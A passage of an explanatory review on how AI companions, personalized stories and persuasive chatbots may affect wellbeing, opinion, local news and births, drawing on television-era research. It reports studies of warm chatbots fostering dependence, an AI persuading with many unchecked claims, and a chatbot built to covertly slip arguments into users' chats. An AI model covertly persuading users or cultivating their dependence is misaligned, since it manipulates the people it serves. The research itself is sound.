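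Attachment, by contrast, grew. People felt sadder each week when the conversations ended, and more so with the warm versions. Those who had talked to a warm version were also about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from research on addiction. They estimate that one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when warm versions were combined with personal topics.

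The comparison between versions is better evidence of dependence than the number of people affected. Overall, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, but both trends are noisy, so some people would fall into that group by chance. People who say in a questionnaire that they want a companion also may not use one. In the two smaller trials, where people were free to continue afterwards, few kept talking to the chatbot.

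Four weeks with a warm version of a chatbot did not improve people's mental or social health compared with a cold one. The estimate for emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. People who discussed personal matters ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed policy. These results compare chatbot users with each other, so they don't show whether using a chatbot was better or worse than not using one. The only comparison with people who had barely used a chatbot was not randomized.

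The AI's memory mattered less than its warmth. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a version that could draw on earlier conversations. These participants noticed the memory, but it mostly made no difference to their attachment or wellbeing. People who talked to a warm version without memory still felt that it had adapted to them.

A company that trains a chatbot on first impressions will therefore overestimate how much users will like a warm chatbot a month later. If it trains on return visits instead, it may reward attachment that lasts after enjoyment fades. The median model released in 2025 was already more than half as warm as the version that produced the strongest attachment, and Kirk and colleagues found that models had become warmer each year since 2023.

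### Do lonely people choose chatbots?

Surveys of real users are more worrying than the trials. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively, or more for company, spent less time with other people in person and had lower wellbeing. The researchers found no clear link between chatbot use and wellbeing once they accounted for in-person time.

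Displacement would look like this, but the link is small. People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation higher spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. Each standard deviation of time with others was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher wellbeing, so this route accounts for a loss of about 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers measured chatbot use and in-person time in the same survey, so they can't tell whether the chatbot replaced friends or made up for a lack of them. Also, 63% of the original users did not answer the second survey.

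Comparing heavy and light users can give a misleading picture of a medium's effects. In West Germany, heavy television viewers were less satisfied than light viewers even though extra viewing made people more satisfied, apparently because less satisfied people watched more. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, found signs of similar selection among chatbot users. They surveyed 2,149 adults in four English-speaking countries up to four times in a year, and between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially at any one time. People who felt more isolated used them more four months later. More use also predicted more isolation later, but only on a single question about feeling emotionally isolated. On a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still used chatbots more later, but more use did not predict less connection.

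Following the same people over time helps address selection, but something else, such as slowly developing depression, could increase both isolation and chatbot use. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Participants used text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and were given personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. Neither the format nor the topic significantly changed loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot for longer did worse on these outcomes, whichever group they were in.

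The experiment can't show whether selection explains all of the apparent harm, as it did in West Germany, because it randomized the kind of chatbot and not the amount of time people spent using it. Every participant had to use a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one. The heavier users may have been lonelier to begin with, or the extra time may have harmed them.

### What a rollout study would need

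*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of this research, concludes that displacement affects some groups of users, but that no one has yet estimated its effect on a whole population. A rollout study would need access to AI companions to vary for reasons that users don't control. Such variation is harder to find than it was for television, because a new app reaches every phone on the same day and mountains don't block it as they blocked some television signals. Laws might provide the variation. If a country barred under-18s from companion apps, researchers could compare people just above and just below that age. They could also use a regulator's temporary ban, or a phone maker's decision to install a companion on one model and not another.

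Researchers would also need to know what people gave up to spend time with AI companions. The American time-use survey has no separate category for chatbots. It counts texting with telephone calls and personal computer use as leisure, so an hour with an AI companion could be recorded under either. Researchers would have to survey people who don't use AI companions too, because some of the harm would be to friends whom users stopped seeing.

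The hardest requirement to meet is size, because a small change in use takes a very large sample to detect. Suppose a new feature raises the share of people who talk to an AI companion every day from 4% to 8%, and daily use makes a person 0.2 standard deviations lonelier. Average loneliness in the places with the feature would rise by only 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008 standard deviations. By a standard rule, detecting this would take about 245,000 people in each group. In many markets, television ownership rose from nothing to 70% of households in five years, so an effect of the same size on people in those households could have been detected with about 800 people in each group. Both sample sizes are minimums, because people who live in the same place share other influences.

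Only official records, such as prescriptions or hospital admissions, cover that many people, and they would miss most ordinary loneliness. A trial could do better by raising use much more sharply. Researchers could offer free AI companion subscriptions to some student halls, chosen at random, but not others, and follow everyone for a year. If loneliness also rose among students who turned the offer down, that would be evidence that companions had taken up time their hallmates would otherwise have spent with these students.

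## Would personalized AI content change beliefs and choices more than broadcast programmes did?

AI media could also change people through its content, as television did. In Brazil, births fell most among women close in age to that year's soap opera heroine. Software could now give every viewer a heroine who shares her age, kind of job and worries. But the Brazilian women knew that their sisters and neighbours were watching the same heroine every evening, and a story made for one person would lack that shared audience.

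### Hearing the same story as the neighbours

Ten years after the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the organization LaBenevolencija produced a radio soap opera about two communities that fall into violence, and a boy and girl from opposite sides who fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace. Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, compared people who listened to it for a year with people who listened to a soap opera about health. The programme barely changed listeners' personal beliefs about prejudice and violence, but it changed their ideas of what other Rwandans did and ought to do, for example about marrying into the other group. It also made them more willing to disagree openly and to cooperate.

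Rwandans usually listen to the radio in groups, and Paluck found signs that discussion played a part, but she did not vary whether people listened together. An experiment in San Bartolomé Quialana, a Mexican village of about 2,500 people, did vary this. In 2013 UNESCO and a local partner made an hour-long audio drama about a loving husband who gradually becomes violent. The village loudspeaker played it, but steep slopes kept the sound from reaching some homes. Randomly chosen households within range got an invitation to come and listen together, while randomly chosen households out of range got a CD to play at home, with a hint that nobody else had one.

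The CD had no detectable effect. People invited to the meeting were 20 percentage points more likely than those who got the CD to sign a petition for a support group for abused women, and 20 points more likely to say they would step in or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife. The survey covered only 340 people, and the two parts of the village may have differed in ways nobody measured. Only about a quarter of the invited households came, though others heard the broadcast from home.

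A hypothetical village shows why a public story might have much more effect than private ones. Of its 100 people, 50 privately disapprove of wife-beating, but each thinks only 20 others do, and nobody will speak up without expecting at least 40 allies. Private stories that convince 20 more people raise disapproval to 70, but nobody speaks up because nobody knows that the others have changed their minds. A broadcast that convinces no one but leads everyone to guess that 45 others disapprove gets all 50 to speak up.

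Broadcast programmes lose the advantage of a shared audience when a choice doesn't depend on other people's support. A woman deciding whether to see a doctor about a lump can act on a story that only she has heard. Personalized stories should therefore have the most influence on private choices and the least on behaviour that neighbours reward or punish.

### A heroine for every viewer

The Brazilian figures give a rough idea of how much matching characters to viewers could add. Globo's effect on births was about 50% larger among women close to the heroine's age than on average. Giving every woman a heroine close to her own age would have raised the average effect by the same proportion, if resemblance explains the whole gap and none of the effect came from sharing a programme with other viewers. Software could match much more than age, so the gain might be larger.

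The shared audience probably did contribute to the influence of broadcast programmes, though. Book clubs, fan communities and conversations at the hairdresser's all depend on shared stories, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that stories customized to one reader may matter to nobody else. *Filter Babel* (2026) calls the result a "crowd of one". Two colleagues can refer back to even a dull chat they had, but someone who spends an evening with an AI companion has no shared experience to discuss with them at lunch the next day.

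A lot of AI entertainment isn't personalized. Kommers and Holtzman (2026), in *AI as Entertainment*, describe Neuro-sama, an AI character that streams live on the video site Twitch and had 165,268 paying subscribers at one point. Viewers pay to influence what it does next, and they all see the result. One character on Character.AI, an overprotective "Guy Best Friend", has had 95 million interactions. His users all know the same character, although no two have had the same conversation with him. Shapiro (2026), in *Infinite Content*, writes that people who can customize everything may still often want the standard version.

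Kommers and Holtzman expect entertainment to become a main business for AI companies, which need returns on enormous investments. Their evidence included Sora, which has since closed. They accept that tailored stories could leave a society with fewer shared stories, and they want developers to measure whether entertainment gives people something meaningful, not just how long it holds their attention.

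### An AI that sets out to persuade

AI can now persuade people better than experts can, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants weren't told which kind of partner they had. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

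| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Its advantage seems to come from giving more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them, and the number of claims predicted persuasion well for both people and AI. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

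The AI also raised more in donations than canvassers did. People given a £1 bonus donated 21 pence more to Save the Children after talking to the AI than after an unrelated chat. Those who talked to a canvasser whose firm had raised funds for the charity for years donated only 7 pence more than after the unrelated chat.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations.

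Media built to hold attention would struggle to persuade people the way the AI did, by packing facts into a conversation that participants were paid to sit through. Someone who opens an app to relax can leave, so a system tuned for return visits would learn to present fewer facts.

### Hints in ordinary conversation

A company could instead slip its argument into chats about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 American voters to use a general-purpose chatbot they had built. After four weeks of normal use, a randomly chosen group got a version that argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally. At the end, some of those who had kept the normal version had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried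 to change their minds.

| | Eight weeks of hints | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 point (could be chance) | 21 points |
| Typical length of the argument | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group assigned to the hints never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Among people who heard an argument because they were assigned to the hints, opinion moved by only 0.07 standard deviations.

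Part of the gap probably comes from timing. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while most of the hints were days or weeks old. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the hints moved opinion by about 0.10 standard deviations, although these people may differ from the others in other ways. If the effect of the open conversation faded as fast as the effects in the British experiments, it would shrink from 0.36 to about 0.05 within months, close to the effect of the hints.

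Users rated the chatbot that dropped hints as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it, though they sent about as many messages as the others during the experiment, when they were being paid to chat. Velez and colleagues also sent people's opening messages to a chatbot told to persuade openly. Software that predicts which replies people prefer scored its answers 0.41 standard deviations lower than the subtle ones. Optimizing for engagement would therefore work against open persuasion, the kind that moved people most.

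Neither experiment tested a story with characters, or lasted anywhere near as long as the years of viewing that produced television's effects. Silvio Berlusconi's channels changed votes after several years of soap operas and quiz shows, with no political argument. The experiments show that a chatbot built to please is unlikely to argue people out of a policy view in two months, but not what effect a favourite character could have over five years.

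### What attention-seeking media talk about

Media can influence politics by choosing which subjects to raise, even without arguing for anything. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026), a review written for the Annual Review of Economics, describes how this happens on American cable news. A channel gains one viewer whether it draws her from a film or from a rival newscast. A politician benefits twice as much from winning an opponent's voter as from winning someone who would have stayed at home, because the opponent also loses a vote. Channels therefore favour subjects that draw people away from entertainment, and about half of their issue coverage concerns culture, while political advertisements mostly concern the economy. Viewers who watch more cable news come to rate cultural issues as more important relative to economic ones.

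Ranking software can have a similar influence. In an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, researchers paid people to switch from a newest-first feed to the algorithmic one, and those people moved towards conservative positions. Switching the other way did not undo this, because users kept following accounts the algorithm had introduced them to. But changing the feeds on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 did not consistently change political attitudes. The effect seems to depend on what each system promotes.

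### Who would report on the council?

American television reduced turnout most in elections that depended on local information, so AI's effect on voting may depend on whether it supplies such information. In an experiment that Capozza and colleagues describe, people who researched political topics with an AI learned as much as people who searched the web. But only about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, according to company figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

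Chatbots also depend on reporters' work and can reduce their income. Researchers used a browser extension to hide Google's AI-written answers from some users, and found that the answers cut clicks on ordinary search results by 39.8% without improving users' experience. At that rate, a local paper that gets half its readers from search would lose a fifth of its audience. Publishers that block AI companies' text-collecting software are disproportionately the largest and most reliable, which leaves chatbots with worse sources.

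Paying by the click makes local reporting harder to sustain. A printed paper could use money from its popular sections to pay its council reporter, but an online outlet can see what each article earns. When a Kenyan news outlet paid its writers per click in an experiment, they produced less local news and more attention-grabbing political stories. Yet readers value local news more than their clicks suggest. Research on which articles lead people to subscribe at a paywall found that readers were very willing to pay for stories about local politics and public health.

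Norwegian newspapers give some reason for hope. As broadband reduced their income, local outlets cut costs, ran fewer tabloid stories and published more of the serious news that readers couldn't find elsewhere. A chatbot that can summarize any published article weakens this strategy, unless its maker pays for the reporting.

Generated news could also suit readers better than the versions outlets choose. Researchers built an app that let people rewrite any story to be simpler, funnier or more politically slanted. By far the most popular version was "Facts Only", which removed opinions, and almost nobody asked for more negative news. Readers were more satisfied with the app but did not read more, so a company that earns money from reading time would gain little by offering the app.

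AI would probably make existing local information easier to find but reduce how much new information reporters produce. If turnout falls as a result, it should fall first in municipal elections and in places with a single struggling paper.

### Characters that answer children

*Sesame Street* improved children's progress through school, while Italian children's scores fell after their televisions filled with cartoons. Unlike the characters in those programmes, a conversational AI character can respond to what a child has just said. In *Elinor's Talking to Me!* (2022), Ying Xu and colleagues tested this with a version of *Elinor Wonders Why*, an American public television cartoon about science, in which Elinor asked the child questions and reacted to the answers. Children who watched this version did better on a test about the episode than children who watched the ordinary broadcast.

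The test covered one episode and came straight after it, so it can't show whether the gain lasted. Another experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests why the conversation helped. They had 117 children aged three to six listen to a story from an adult or a conversational agent, with or without questions along the way. The questions improved the children's understanding, and the agent's questions had much the same effect as the adult's. Such a character could help a child a good deal if it replaced an ordinary cartoon, but little or not at all if it replaced her father reading to her.

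The same ability could instead be used to increase watch time. A character that notices a child struggling with a question can explain it, or can drop the question before she gets bored and closes the app. Kommers and Holtzman point out that software designers usually treat friction as a fault, while scholars in the humanities think it helps make an experience memorable. They also complain that AI developers have no agreed measure of good entertainment. This is easier to solve for educational programmes, because a curriculum states in advance what a child should learn, and a company could train a character on test results as readily as on minutes watched. But test results take longer to collect, and advertising revenue depends on watch time.

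### Dating, marriage and births

No study seems to have measured the effect of AI media on dating, marriage or births yet. Each mechanism would affect a different group.

| Mechanism | Expected effect | Who should change most |
|---|---|---|
| AI companions take time from courtship | Fewer couples and later first births | Single people in their teens and twenties |
| Chatbots give private advice on contraception | Fewer unplanned births | Teenagers and people who rarely see a doctor |
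| Chatbots help people practise awkward conversations | More couples | Shy single people |
| Generated stories offer role models | Depends on the families in the stories | Parents deciding whether to have another child |

Globo's soap operas mostly led older women to stop having children sooner. If AI media mainly displaces courtship, births should instead fall mostly among young people who have no partner. That decline would be hard to detect, because smartphones may already have been reducing births in the same group.

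The prediction for role models is the least certain, because engagement optimization changes who chooses the families on screen. Globo's writers kept families small partly to limit the cast, and women who had grown up with six siblings watched them anyway. A system that learns each viewer's taste would instead show large, happy families to a woman who likes them and glamorous childless heroines to one who prefers those. Each might become surer of what she already wanted, and their lives could diverge further while the national birth rate stayed the same.
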